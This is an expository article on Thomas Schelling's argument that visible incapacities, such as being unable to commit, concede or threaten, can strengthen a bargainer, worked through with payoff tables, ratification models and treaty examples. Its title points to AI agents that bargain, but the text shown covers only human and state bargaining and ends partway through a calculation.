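# Schelling's argument that incapacity can strengthen a bargainer, and AI agents that cannot threaten

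## Bargaining, commitment and the two meanings of inability to commit

Parties bargain when each would gain from an agreement but they disagree about its terms. In 1956 the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can do better because the other side can see that he is unable to do something, such as raise his offer, hand over money or receive a message. More money, more options and more freedom to act, which are usually considered advantages, often work against a bargainer in his view. The argument became a standard part of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It now also applies to AI agents that bargain for people, because developers can choose which abilities those agents lack, including the ability to threaten.

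### The bargaining range

Suppose a buyer would pay at most $20,000 for a house and the seller would accept no less than $15,000. Any price between those figures leaves both better off than no sale, and these prices make up the bargaining range. The disagreement outcome is what each side gets if they fail to agree, which here means the seller keeps his house and the buyer keeps his money.

Now suppose that each knows the other's limit, and that they are about to settle at $18,000. The buyer would gain $2,000 and the seller $3,000. But the seller can point out that the buyer would still gain at $18,500, and would surely pay that rather than lose the house. The buyer can reply that the seller would still gain at $17,500. Both are right, and the same arguments would apply if they changed the price. Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "there is no resting place," because at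 every point in the range at least one party would have given more ground, and the other knows it. Agreement would be easier if the limits were secret, since the buyer could then at least pretend to have reached his.

Economists had long treated this as a gap in their theory. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, says the standard result for one buyer facing one seller was that the outcome is indeterminate. The mathematician John Nash had offered a solution in 1950, but he derived it for two highly rational people who know each other's position perfectly, and he left out the haggling. Schelling had a good deal of experience with haggling. He joined the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for postwar Europe, in 1948, and Fontaine traces the essay to negotiations over foreign aid rather than to the nuclear strategy for which Schelling later became known.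 The idea itself was older. Schelling recalled in a short memoir, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that it came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, rather than the book itself.

Schelling proposed looking for the outcome in the tactics people use, since the logic of the situation does not supply one. The tactics that interested him all involve a voluntary and irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice. "The power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself," he wrote, and he summed up the paradox of bargaining as "weakness is often strength". Four years later, the essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), which also analyzes threats, promises and broken communication as moves in formal games. When he shared the economics prize in 2005, the Nobel committee credited him in the Nobel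 Prize's *Press release* with showing that a party can strengthen its position by overtly worsening its own options.

### The house and the $5,000 bet

A buyer who wants to hold the price at $16,000 has to convince the seller that he will not pay more. Saying so is useless, because the seller knows the house is worth more than that to the buyer. Schelling's answer is to make the claim true. A buyer who likes the house because it is near his business could do this clumsily by moving the business, but the house would then be worth only $16,000 to him, and he would gain nothing by buying it at that price.

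A bet works better. The buyer makes an irrevocable, legally enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for the house. If he pays more, he forfeits $5,000. His gain from buying is now $20,000 minus the price, less another $5,000 if the price is above $16,000.

| Price | Buyer's gain without the bet | Buyer's gain with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
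| $16,001 | $3,999 | −$1,001 |
| $18,000 | $2,000 | −$3,000 |
| $19,000 | $1,000 | −$4,000 |

Walking away gives the buyer zero, so he would now refuse any price above $16,000. The seller can work this out too, so he has to choose between $16,000 and no sale. Unless he is angry enough to keep the house out of spite, he sells for $1,000 more than his minimum. The buyer never pays the forfeit. Moving the business would have destroyed the buyer's gain at every price, whereas the bet destroys it only at prices above $16,000.

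The forfeit must be at least $4,000, which is the buyer's gain at a price of $16,000. With any smaller forfeit, he would still accept some higher price. If the forfeit were $3,000, he would pay up to almost $17,000, and a patient seller could push him there, leaving the buyer with almost no gain and the third party with $3,000. Schelling observes that a penalty too small to bind is simply a loss that a player imposes on himself. The buyer's ceiling must also be no lower than the seller's minimum. If that minimum had been $17,000, the bet would have prevented a sale worth $3,000 to the two of them together, which is a risk of any immovable position.

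The seller can also get around the bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and warning him that the house will otherwise sell for $16,000. The third party collects nothing if it sells at that price, so he has reason to accept. Once he does, the buyer can again pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows it. Schelling concluded that a contract of this kind mostly shifts the negotiation to the third party, in the hope that he will be harder to reach or less willing to give way. Bets with many people would hold better, because the seller would have to track them all down.

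### Commitment, threat and promise

A bargainer has an incapacity when he lacks an option, or when taking it would leave him so much worse off that he would not do so. The bet gives the buyer an incapacity, since he can no longer sensibly pay $17,000. An incapacity is visible if, before the other side commits itself, it knows about the incapacity and the bargainer knows that it knows. If the buyer's incapacity is not visible, the seller may hold out for $18,000, and the buyer will have to refuse a house he wanted.

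A *commitment* is a step that binds a party in advance to an act, or to a rule for responding, that it might later prefer to abandon. People make small ones all the time. Someone who expects an unwelcome dinner invitation can arrange a prior engagement, and by the time the invitation arrives he has no free evening to surrender. (Failing that, Schelling suggests, he can deliberately catch cold.)

A *threat* is a conditional commitment to harm the other side, at some harm to oneself, unless they meet a demand. For example, a driver who means to bump any car that does not give way is making a threat. The party that makes or considers a threat is the threatener, and the party it is aimed at is the target. A threat differs from a warning because carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he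 would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would probably rather not shoot when the moment comes. The trespasser will doubt him unless he has somehow left himself no choice. The threatener hopes never to carry out the threat, and the more certain it looks that he will, the less likely he is to have to.

A *promise* is a commitment made to the other party, which that party can enforce or release. When a borrower signs for a loan, for example, the lender can sue him for the money or forgive the debt. Schelling notes that textbooks on company law mention a "right" to be sued, and explains that firms want this right because nobody lends to a firm that no court can hold to its word. The buyer's bet differs from a promise because he must owe the forfeit to someone other than the seller. If the seller could release him from the bet, the seller would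 do so at once and ask for more money.

Threats are often paired with promises. A target who expects to be harmed whether or not he complies has no reason to comply, so the threatener may also need to bind himself not to inflict the harm if the target complies.

### Two claims about binding oneself

Schelling's famous line links a weakness to a power. The buyer is weak because he cannot go above $16,000, but he became weak by using an ability that many buyers lack, which is to make a bet that a court would enforce. In a country whose courts ignore bets, he would be back in the open range of possible prices and could rely only on persuasion. A buyer who visibly has only $16,000 and no credit does not need this ability, since he gets the same price without binding himself. Schelling also remarks that a sophisticated negotiator may struggle to look as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. But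 a bargainer who has to create his own incapacity can follow the advice to give up the freedom to concede only if he is able to commit.

The disadvantage of lacking that ability is easiest to see in an imaginary society that Schelling describes, where everyone accepts the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If the buyer says "$16,000, cross my heart", he wins, unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart". Bargaining becomes a race to say the words first. If the two must deal by letter, each may sign an oath to an incompatible price before the other's arrives. This clash of commitments prevents a sale, and both sides lose.

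Schelling then supposes that only some of the population belong to the cult whose members can bind themselves with the oath, and that everyone knows who they are. A member's stated price is final, but an outsider who names one is known to be "only 'bargaining'". With the figures used above, a seller outside the cult who faces a buyer inside it sells for $16,000 and gains $1,000. If their memberships were reversed, the seller could swear to $19,000 and gain $4,000. The house and both men's wishes are the same in the two cases, so the $3,000 difference comes from who can take the oath.

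Schelling thought it remarkable that, in practice, people and nations have no simple, universal way to make such commitments, and that most of the available methods are ambiguous or uncertain. Who can commit, and how convincingly, therefore depends on laws, customs and institutions, and has to be worked out case by case.

Schelling also claims that the inability to commit, so far treated as a handicap, can help a bargainer. Nobody can force a person to bind himself if he has no means of doing it. This claim appears in the essay only in a footnote and a remark a page from the end, which may be why readers have mostly remembered his point about the ability to commit. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, quotes the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who credited Schelling with first pointing out the strategic importance of "an ability or inability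 to make firm commitments".

The cult shows how this protection works. If a robber stops two rich men who have no cash on them, one a member and the other an outsider, he can make the member swear, cross his heart, to bring $1,000 tomorrow, and the member will bring it. The same oath from the outsider is worthless, so a robber who knows this has no reason to demand it. Schelling describes a holdup man who likewise can get nothing from a rich victim without cash unless he takes a hostage while he waits for payment. In a note on threats that demand a promise, he adds that a victim who can attach a penalty to breaking his own promise is at a disadvantage, because that ability makes him able to comply.

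The outsider's protection fails if his wallet is full, because then the robber does not need a promise. The robber also has to know that the outsider's oath would not bind him; otherwise he may commit himself to the threat anyway, and both of them will suffer.

The remark near the end of the essay concerns two players, North and East, who have two matters to settle, and the outcome depends on the order in which they settle them. Suppose North and East keep shops on the same street. This week they must both sign an application for a car park that is worth $10,000 to each of them. Next month North alone will decide whether to open on Sundays, which would earn him $3,000 and cost East the same amount. East would like to tell North, "I won't sign this week unless you stay closed on Sundays."

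If North cannot bind himself, this does not help East. North may agree, but next month the application will be in and he will open on Sundays. East can foresee that, and refusing to sign would cost him $10,000 without changing what happens on Sundays, so East signs. North ends up with $13,000 and East with $7,000.

Suppose instead that North can sign a contract with a penalty heavy enough to keep him closed. East can now demand the contract first, and if East can commit himself to the threat, North has to choose between $10,000 with the contract and $3,000 without it. He signs, and they end with $10,000 each. The power to commit has cost North $3,000. Schelling argues that North's ability to commit himself is a disadvantage here because it lets East force him to settle the later matter first.

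The result depends on the order of events. If the decision about Sundays came before the application, East could watch what North did and respond, and North's inability to bind himself would not protect him. If North could irrevocably bind himself to Sunday opening before East said anything, the same ability that exposed him would protect him. His inability also has a disadvantage when nobody is making threats. Suppose Sunday closing were worth $5,000 to East. East would gladly pay $4,000 for it this week and North would gladly accept, but they could not make the deal because North cannot guarantee that he will close on Sundays.

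The two claims are therefore compatible, and the cases differ in who wants the commitment. The seller outside the cult wants to bind himself to $19,000 and loses because he cannot. On the road, it is the robber who wants the outsider to be bound, and the same inability saves the outsider $1,000.

### Five incapacities

Inability to commit is only one of the incapacities a bargainer may have. Of the five below, four remove a way of giving in to pressure and one removes a way of applying it.

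- A bargainer is unable to concede when, for instance, the principal for whom he acts has fixed his terms and cannot be reached to change them.
- He is unable to pay when he does not have the money, or when the law has frozen it.
- He is unable to promise or prove compliance when he has no way to guarantee or show that he did as he was told, like a voter under a compulsory secret ballot.
- He is unable to receive messages when a demand cannot get through to him, or when he could not understand it if it did.
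- He is unable to threaten when he has no means of binding himself to harm the other side if they refuse him.

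## Why worse options can produce a better outcome

Each of these incapacities takes something away from a bargainer, yet it can leave him better off. Schelling calls this the paradox of strategic advantage. A change that worsens some or even all of a player's possible outcomes, and improves none of them, may be "distinctly — even dramatically — advantageous for the player so disadvantaged." He thought hardly any other principle showed so well what is peculiar to situations that mix conflict with common interest.

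### North, East and the evening trade

The simplest example is a game that the 1956 essay introduces as a case of deterrence and then alters in the essay's last paragraph. Schelling drew the game as four points on a graph, but a story and some figures make it easier to follow.

North and East again keep shops on the same street, and both close at six. North would like to stay open until nine, which would win him some of East's customers. East could respond by cutting his prices, which would wipe out both men's profits. Their weekly profits, in thousands of dollars with North's first, are:

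| | East keeps his prices | East cuts his prices |
|---|---|---|
| North closes at six | 1, 2 | −1, 0 |
| North stays open until nine | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If nobody can make threats, North gets his way and the outcome is (2, 1), whoever acts first. If North acts first and stays open, East earns $1,000 at his usual prices and nothing at lower ones, so he keeps his usual prices. If East sets his prices first, North stays open whatever East charges, so East again does best to keep his usual prices.

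East can do better by committing himself to a threat. Suppose he signs a contract to pay a supplier $2,000 in any week when North stays open late and East doesn't cut his prices. North can now earn $1,000 by closing at six or nothing by staying open, so he closes at six and the outcome is (1, 2). The threat has to be conditional, because if East bound himself to low prices whatever North did, North would stay open and neither would earn anything.

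Suppose that, before East signs anything, North's landlord adds a clause to the lease that charges North $2,000 for any week in which he closes before nine. Closing at six would now lose North $1,000. (The clause also lowers his profit in the top right-hand corner from −1 to −3, but neither man would choose to end up there.) If East made the same threat, North would stay open, because making nothing is better than losing $1,000. East would then make nothing too, whereas he earns $1,000 if he keeps quiet. East therefore makes no threat, and they end at (2, 1). The clause has raised North's profit from $1,000 to $2,000, and he never has to pay the charge.

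The size of the charge matters a great deal:

| Charge for closing early | North's profit if he gives in to the threat | His profit if he defies it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $0 | East threatens, and North earns $1,000 |
| $500 | $500 | $0 | East threatens, and North earns $500 |
| $900 | $100 | $0 | East threatens, and North earns $100 |
| $1,100 | −$100 | $0 | East makes no threat, and North earns $2,000 |
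| $2,000 | −$1,000 | $0 | East makes no threat, and North earns $2,000 |

Each dollar added to the charge costs North a dollar, up to a charge of $1,000. Just above $1,000, his profit jumps to $2,000. A bargainer who makes giving in somewhat harder may therefore do worse than one who leaves his options unchanged.

North can earn more even if all of his possible outcomes get worse. If the landlord also raised the rent by $100 a week, each of North's four possible profits would be lower than under his original lease, which had no clause. He would still earn $1,900, compared with $1,000 under the original lease.

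### Five premises, and what happens without them

The argument that the clause protects North depends on five premises:

1. Carrying out the threat would leave East worse off than not carrying it out.
2. East works out what North would do, and acts accordingly.
3. North's incapacity is visible, so East knows that the clause exists.
4. The clause is in force before East commits himself to the threat.
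5. Nobody can cancel the clause or buy North out of it.

If all five conditions hold, East can see that a threat would cost him $1,000 and gain him nothing. If any fails, North can lose the benefit of the clause, and he often ends up worse off than he would have been without it.

An incapacity of this kind protects a target only from people who would rather not do what they threaten. Suppose that cutting prices would bring East so many new customers that he would earn $1,500 even while North stayed open. East would then cut his prices out of self-interest, and telling North so would be a warning. With an ordinary lease, North would close at six and both men would do better than in a price war, which fits Schelling's observation that a successful warning of this kind benefits both parties. With the clause in his lease, North cannot afford to close, so he stays open, East cuts his prices, and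 North earns nothing.

East may know about the clause but misjudge its effect. If he assumes that any shopkeeper facing a price war will back down, he will sign his contract with the supplier, North will stay open, and neither will earn anything. Schelling discusses a similar difficulty for a man who has a bear by the tail. The bear can choose sensibly between alternatives it perceives, but it cannot work out what the man would do, so the man has to spell out the bargain. North might likewise have to send East the figures.

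If East has not seen the lease, his decision depends on the probability *p* he assigns to such a clause. If he makes the threat, he earns $2,000 when there is no clause and nothing when there is one, so he expects $2,000 × (1 − *p*). If he keeps quiet, he earns $1,000 for certain, so he makes the threat whenever *p* is below one half. If he puts *p* at 30%, he expects $1,400 from the threat and makes it. If the lease does contain the clause, North then earns nothing.

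East can also make a gentler threat. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), argues that a country unsure whether its opponent would prefer war to a negotiated outcome often does best to commit to retaliating with a probability of less than one, because a modest risk of war may be enough to deter. East could commit to tossing a coin, weighted slightly towards a price war, if North opens late. Without the clause, North would then expect slightly less than $1,000 from staying open, so he would close. If North turned out to have the clause, East would still have almost an even chance of avoiding the price war. East therefore gains from making the threat as long as he thinks the probability that North has the clause is below about two-thirds. Mere suspicion that a target cannot give in thus protects him less when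 the other side can threaten a risk of harm than when it can threaten only certain harm.

Even an incapacity that everybody can see can fail to protect a bargainer if the timing is wrong. If East signs his contract on Monday and North signs his lease on Tuesday, North has to stay open and East has to cut his prices in response. The same thing happens if both sign on Monday, each without knowing what the other is doing. Schelling warns that it does no good to be out of town "when the messenger arrives with the committed threat." His example of committing in time is police officers who carry numbered traffic tickets that they cannot erase. If an officer writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver, the driver has nothing to gain by threatening him.

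The landlord could still undo this protection by accepting a payment to release North, like the third party to the house buyer's bet. East could offer the landlord up to $1,000, the amount East would gain from being able to threaten North again. North might also buy his own release. If the landlord would release him for $400, North would respond to a committed threat by paying the $400, closing at six and keeping $600. East can foresee this, so he would make the threat, and the clause would cost North $400. To be safe, North needs a landlord who would charge either man more than $1,000. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences makes the general point that commitments that are cheap to reverse will not elicit large concessions.

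A table of profits shows whether a threat is costly to carry out, but not who knows what, who acts when, or whom a third party might release. The shopkeepers' table shows that North earns more by staying open in both columns, but gives no sign that East could stop him. Myerson says that reducing a game to a table of complete plans tends to suppress questions about information and timing, and that Schelling's examples showed how much depends on them. Schelling builds the missing moves into a larger table for a game in which each player has two choices and one of them can commit himself in advance, and he needs twelve rows and eight columns. For a game with three choices each and a few more opportunities to commit, he says the number of columns would exceed a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros).

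### Why the paradox needs a second person, and some common interest

If North faced the weather instead of East, he would choose his hours by comparing what he could expect to earn from each, given the chance of a wet evening. The landlord's clause could not help him, because his lease has no effect on the weather. More generally, worse options can never benefit a lone decision-maker who chooses well. If some options lose value or are removed, and none gains value, the value of the best remaining option either stays the same or falls.

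Dieters and others who seem to benefit from restricting their own choices are only an apparent exception, because they are still dealing with somebody whose choice they want to change, namely themselves a few days later. Schelling repeats an example from the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in which someone who does not trust himself to diet bets that he will. He adds the case of a smoker who goes on holiday deep in the wilds without cigarettes.

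A second person is not enough if the two have nothing in common. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in chess or in poker for two. Suppose that both players are rational and know the rules and payoffs. Write *u*(*x*, *y*) for what North gains when he does *x* and East does *y*. For each *x*, East will choose whichever *y* is worst for North, so North should choose the *x* whose worst result is best. The most that he can guarantee himself is

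*v* = max over *x* of [min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*)].

If the players can also choose at random between their tactics, North receives exactly *v* in any such game with a finite number of tactics. Suppose some of North's payoffs fall and East's rise to match, so the game remains zero-sum. The worst result of each *x* is then no higher than before, so the best of those worst results cannot have risen. Removing one of North's tactics cannot raise it either. If one tactic guarantees him $3 and another $1, losing the $1 tactic makes no difference and losing the $3 tactic costs him $2.

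The same conclusion follows from the premise that carrying out the threat would hurt East too. In a zero-sum game, anything that hurts North helps East by the same amount, so East already does North as much harm as he can. He has no threat that he would prefer not to carry out, so an incapacity cannot protect North from one. But in the shopkeepers' game, both men want to avoid a price war. This common interest is why East can threaten one, and why he gives up the threat when he sees that it would fail.

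This difference also reverses the value of secrecy. A poker player hides his cards and his plans, whereas North should make his lease public. Schelling considers this the most striking contrast between the two kinds of game. He adds that being known to be ignorant can protect a player from a threat when interests are mixed, but gives no such advantage in pure conflict. The argument assumes that the players are rational and informed. A chess player may win because his bad position has made his opponent careless, but then he has profited from the opponent's mistake.

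### Commitment as a reduction of one's own payoffs

The landlord forced the clause on North, but it would have worked just as well if North had asked for it. In chapter 5 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argues that a player who makes a commitment, a threat or a promise "selectively reduces — visibly and irreversibly — some of his own payoffs". The strategist Daniel Ellsberg independently reached the same formulation. A penalty for departing from a plan is equivalent to subtracting that penalty from every payoff the player could get only by departing.

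Both shopkeepers try to gain an advantage by reducing one of their own payoffs. If North opens late and East keeps his prices, East's contract with his supplier turns his $1,000 profit into a $1,000 loss. North's lease lowers North's profit from closing early. Whoever is visibly the first to reduce the right payoff wins. A borrower's promise likewise reduces what he would get by keeping the money.

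Schelling gives a numerical example that could describe two firms, each choosing between two plug designs. The second firm has to choose first. Each pair of payoffs below lists the first firm's gain, then the second's.

| | Second firm chooses the old plug | Second firm chooses the new plug |
|---|---|---|
| First firm chooses the old plug | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| First firm chooses the new plug | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

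Without a commitment, both firms use the old plug. The second firm chooses it because it knows that the first will follow, and the first firm gets 2. Suppose instead that, before the second firm chooses, the first agrees to forfeit 5 if it uses the old plug. Its payoffs in the top row fall to −3 and −4. The second firm now knows that the first will use the new plug either way, so the second would get 1 from the old plug and 2 from the new one. It chooses the new plug, and the first firm gets 5. Any forfeit above 2 would have been enough.

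Economists have used the same reasoning to explain investments that look wasteful. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes work by Michael Spence and Avinash Dixit in the late 1970s, in which a firm builds an expensive plant that makes each additional unit cheap to produce. This may raise the firm's average cost. But competitors can see that it will now produce a lot, so they compete less aggressively, and the firm may gain more from that than it loses through inefficiency.

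If giving in would already leave a player badly off, he does not have to do anything to commit himself. An army with no bridge behind it deters an attacker equally well whether a flood or its own general destroyed the bridge. A sufficiently severe and certain fine for paying blackmail likewise deters blackmailers without any action by the potential victim. An incapacity that nobody chose, such as poverty or a badly drafted lease, can therefore work as well as a deliberate commitment.

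### How an improvement can hurt

If lower payoffs can help a player, higher ones ought to be able to harm him, and Schelling shows in a footnote that they can. His figures would fit a man who is thinking of building a factory next to somebody's house. In thousands of dollars, with the owner's gain first, the possible outcomes are:

| | Without a guarantee | With a guarantee of $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
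| The owner does not build | 1, 10 | 1, 10 |
| He builds, and the neighbour sues | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| He builds, and the neighbour lets him | 10, 1 | 8, 3 |

Without the guarantee, the neighbour would sue, because he would get $2,000 by suing and only $1,000 by putting up with the factory. The owner can foresee this, so he does not build, and the neighbour keeps his $10,000.

Now suppose that the owner binds himself to pay the neighbour $2,000 if he builds and the neighbour does not sue. The guarantee raises one of the neighbour's payoffs and lowers none. The neighbour would now get $3,000 by putting up with the factory, so he would no longer sue. The owner therefore builds and gets $8,000, which is $7,000 more than before. The guarantee leaves the neighbour $7,000 worse off.

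The neighbour was safe only while everyone could see that he would prefer to sue. A payment of just over $1,000 changes that preference, although it is far too little to make up for the factory. Schelling observes that a player in the neighbour's position would prefer that the other player be unable to commit to such a benefit. The neighbour would keep his $10,000 if he could visibly and irrevocably give up his right to any compensation before the owner decided.

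A new legal right can do similar harm. Schelling cites an argument against giving incurably ill people the right to authorise their own deaths, based on how it would affect old patients who already suspect that those around them want to be rid of them. Such patients could come under pressure to use the right, which cannot happen if they don't have it.

### Whether this is only the advantage of moving first

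A sceptic might say that this is just the familiar advantage of moving first. If North had irreversibly switched to late opening before East spoke, he would have earned his $2,000 without help from a landlord. The house buyer's bet also works by committing the buyer before the seller acts, and the firm that wanted the new plug gained by fixing its choice first.

Schelling largely accepts this for commitments to a single course of action. He says the power to commit oneself in such games is equivalent to "first move", but adds that the contest is not like a foot race. The other player still has to respond, and the seller can still refuse to sell.

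But moving first does not help East in the shopkeepers' game, because he gets $1,000 whether he sets his prices first or second. He gets $2,000 only if he lets North choose first and binds himself in advance to a particular response. Schelling therefore describes a threat as "a commitment to a strategy for second move." The factory owner moves first with or without the guarantee, but he gets $1,000 in one case and $8,000 in the other, so the order of moves cannot explain the difference.

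The clearest counterexample is the car park from the 1956 essay, where North's inability to bind himself kept East from forcing him to move first.

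## Being unable to concede

The house buyer's bet bound him only as long as the third party refused to release him. A bargainer's limit is firmer when someone else decides what he may accept and the other side cannot influence that person. Schelling's first example is a union whose officials want a wage of $2 and expect management to counter with $1.60. Before the talks, the officials stir up their members by telling them that the company can afford $2, and perhaps even that a negotiator who comes back with much less must be incompetent. The officials would then lose their jobs or their control over the members if they signed for $1.60. Management now faces a strike that the officials cannot prevent, even though they put themselves in that position.

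Schelling's other main example is the US government. If the president's negotiators are free to make the best deal they can get, foreign governments may guess that the negotiators would rather give way than break off the talks, and wait for them to do so. Waiting is pointless if a law fixes the American position and Congress will not meet in time to change it. He adds that governments without such a law often try to create a substitute by making public statements that turn opinion at home against any concession.

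A limit of this kind usually works only if other people will learn the outcome. Union officials who stake their reputation on a $2 wage can retreat if the final wage stays secret, so a party with no public of its own may insist on closed talks. The demand also needs a principle behind it. Schelling doubts that anyone could commit firmly to $2.07½, because $2.02¼ would look much the same, but a union could commit to a principle such as cost-of-living increases and arrive at that figure. If management can then show that a smaller rise still follows from the same principle, the officials can accept it without looking beaten.

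### Ratification and the Schelling conjecture

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, built a general account of diplomacy on this idea. His negotiator bargains at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with legislators, parties and interest groups at home. Any deal must be ratified. Putnam uses ratification to mean every domestic process needed to endorse the deal or carry it out, from a Senate vote to trade unions' cooperation with an austerity programme. He calls the set of deals that could be ratified the negotiator's *win-set*.

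Large win-sets make agreement more likely, since a deal has to lie inside both sides' sets. But the larger a negotiator's win-set appears, the more the other side can get him to concede. If it is small, he can reply that he would gladly accept their proposal but his legislature never would. Political scientists use the term *Schelling conjecture* for the claim that such a constraint helps the negotiator.

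Suppose two governments, A and B, have to share a catch of 10,000 tonnes of fish, and neither country may fish without a treaty. If both governments are free to sign anything, they settle on 5,000 tonnes each. But if A's parliament announces that it will reject any treaty that gives A less than 6,000 tonnes, an even split is no longer possible, and B has to choose between at most 4,000 tonnes and no fish.

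A's gain depends on how the two bargain over the remaining splits. They may stay as close to an even split as the parliaments allow, or they may settle in the middle of the remaining range. *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations* (Clark, Duchesne and Meunier, 2000) assumes the latter in a similar illustration. The table gives the results in thousands of tonnes, with A's share first.

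| A's minimum | B's minimum | Shares A could still get | Closest to an even split | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 to 10 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 4 | None | 4 to 10 | 5, 5 | 7, 3 |
| 6 | None | 6 to 10 | 6, 4 | 8, 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 to 7 | 6, 4 | 6.5, 3.5 |
| 6 | 4 | Only 6 | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |
| 6 | 6 | None | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

B's government may copy A and ask its own parliament to set a minimum. A minimum of 3 or 4 does no harm and may win back some of what B lost. But a minimum of 6 makes a treaty impossible, because the two parliaments together then require 12 when only 10 are available. Neither negotiator can accept 5, even though both countries would be better off with 5 each than with no treaty.

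If the two minimums, *a* and *b*, add up to more than 10, agreement is impossible and A gets nothing. Otherwise, A's share under the last column's rule is 5 + (*a* − *b*)/2, so each extra tonne that A's parliament insists on brings A half a tonne.

Putnam found both effects in diplomatic history. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Before the Falklands War, by contrast, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements that one capital or the other rejected for domestic reasons. Putnam thinks war was virtually inevitable once it was clear that the two win-sets did not overlap.

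A negotiator who cannot control his legislature also has difficulty making promises. Putnam calls it *involuntary defection* when a negotiator wants to keep an agreement but cannot. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, for instance, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Other governments then became warier of American offers, and in 1974 Congress guaranteed future trade deals a vote without amendments. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, President Carter's team had to persuade its partners that domestic politics severely limited what he could promise on energy, but that he could deliver what he did promise. A legislature therefore helps its negotiator most when it is hard to satisfy and other governments can predict what it will approve.

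The same summit shows why claims of domestic opposition should not be taken at face value. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, publicly resisted demands for an economic stimulus but finally agreed to one worth 1% of national output. The foreign pressure succeeded because the German government was divided. According to Putnam, Schmidt privately wanted the stimulus and let his partners push him into it, because his opponents at home would otherwise have blocked it.

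### What the formal models found

Most early models of the conjecture constrained only one negotiator. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, constrained both. If one constraint is high and the other is low or medium, the more constrained negotiator gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, and the other gets a worse one. The fishing treaty follows this pattern when A's minimum is 6 and B's is 3 or 4.

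But Tarar also found that when the negotiators have incomplete information, agreement can come so late that both do worse than they would have without constraints. This happens in one equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither side would want to change on its own). In other cases, some of the advantage remains.

A much simpler game than Tarar's, based on the fishing treaty, can show how uncertainty might reverse the result. Suppose B makes one final offer, either 5 or 6, without knowing whether A's parliament would accept 5. If B offers 6, it keeps 4 for certain. If it offers 5, it keeps 5 unless the parliament refuses, which B thinks will happen with probability *p*. B's expected catch from offering 5 is therefore 5 × (1 − *p*), so it offers 5 whenever *p* is below one in five. If A's parliament insists on 6, A then gets nothing, whereas it would have got 5 with a compliant parliament.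 When *p* is above one in five, B offers 6, so A gains an extra 1,000 tonnes from B's suspicion even if its parliament would have accepted 5.

Whether the conjecture holds also depends on who is uncertain about what the legislature will accept. As Clark and colleagues explain, Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff concluded in 1996 that it holds only under quite limited conditions. They had assumed that negotiators are unsure about their own legislature, because they wanted to explain why legislatures sometimes reject treaties. In a 1995 model, Clark and Duchesne had assumed instead that the foreign negotiators are unsure, and they found a more robust effect. A negotiator can then exaggerate how difficult his legislature is. Clark and colleagues think this may often succeed, because the foreign negotiator learns a good deal about his counterpart but much less about a parliament he never meets.

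Another objection is that a legislature may rule out good deals as well as bad ones. A's government might be happy to let B's boats use its harbours in return for 7,000 tonnes of fish. If its parliament refuses to open the harbours on any terms, A loses a deal it wanted. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, notes that this ambiguity led to a long series of models with conflicting results. He traces some of the conflict to their shared assumption that legislators only compare the treaty in front of them with having no treaty. Under that assumption, a parliament that prefers any treaty to none would approve whatever its government signed, so it could not affect the terms.

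In Humphreys's model, two negotiators take turns making offers, and any deal they reach needs the legislature's approval. If the legislature refuses, the talks continue, and everyone loses from the delay. All three prefer every possible deal to none, so the legislature would have no influence in the older models. But a legislature that thinks ahead may reject an acceptable deal today if it expects a better one later, and the foreign negotiator has to take that into account.

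In this setting, Humphreys finds that the conjecture holds very generally, except when the negotiators are very impatient and what they are dividing is hard to split. A negotiator benefits when she and her ratifier disagree about the matters in dispute between the two countries and agree about everything else. A parliament can therefore strengthen its government without any fixed minimum, if it can send the negotiators back to the table.

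### When both sides bind themselves

The fishing governments could have avoided disaster if B had seen A's minimum before setting its own, but Schelling's bargainers who sign oaths by letter cannot see each other's oaths first. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) name Vincent Crawford's 1982 model as an early formal treatment of the problem. They say that the results of this and later models depend heavily on what happens when a bargainer tries to back down. If each side knows exactly how much the other would lose by backing down, and both can choose whether to do so, the models generally predict agreement. Commitments then affect how the gains are divided but do not reduce the total.

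Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2008. In their model, an attempt to commit may fail, and both sides end up trying to bind themselves to demanding everything. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, this conflict may be unavoidable when the parties can attempt commitments only before the negotiations and those attempts are not certain to succeed.

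A simplified version of the fishing talks shows why uncertain success is dangerous. Before they meet, each government can try to bind itself to demanding all 10,000 tonnes, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. If only one succeeds, that government gets the whole catch. If neither does, they split the catch evenly, and if both do, there is no treaty.

If B tries, A's expected catch is:

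- 10*q*(1 − *q*) + 5(1 − *q*)² = 5(1 − *q*²) if A also tries
- 5(1 − *q*) if A does not

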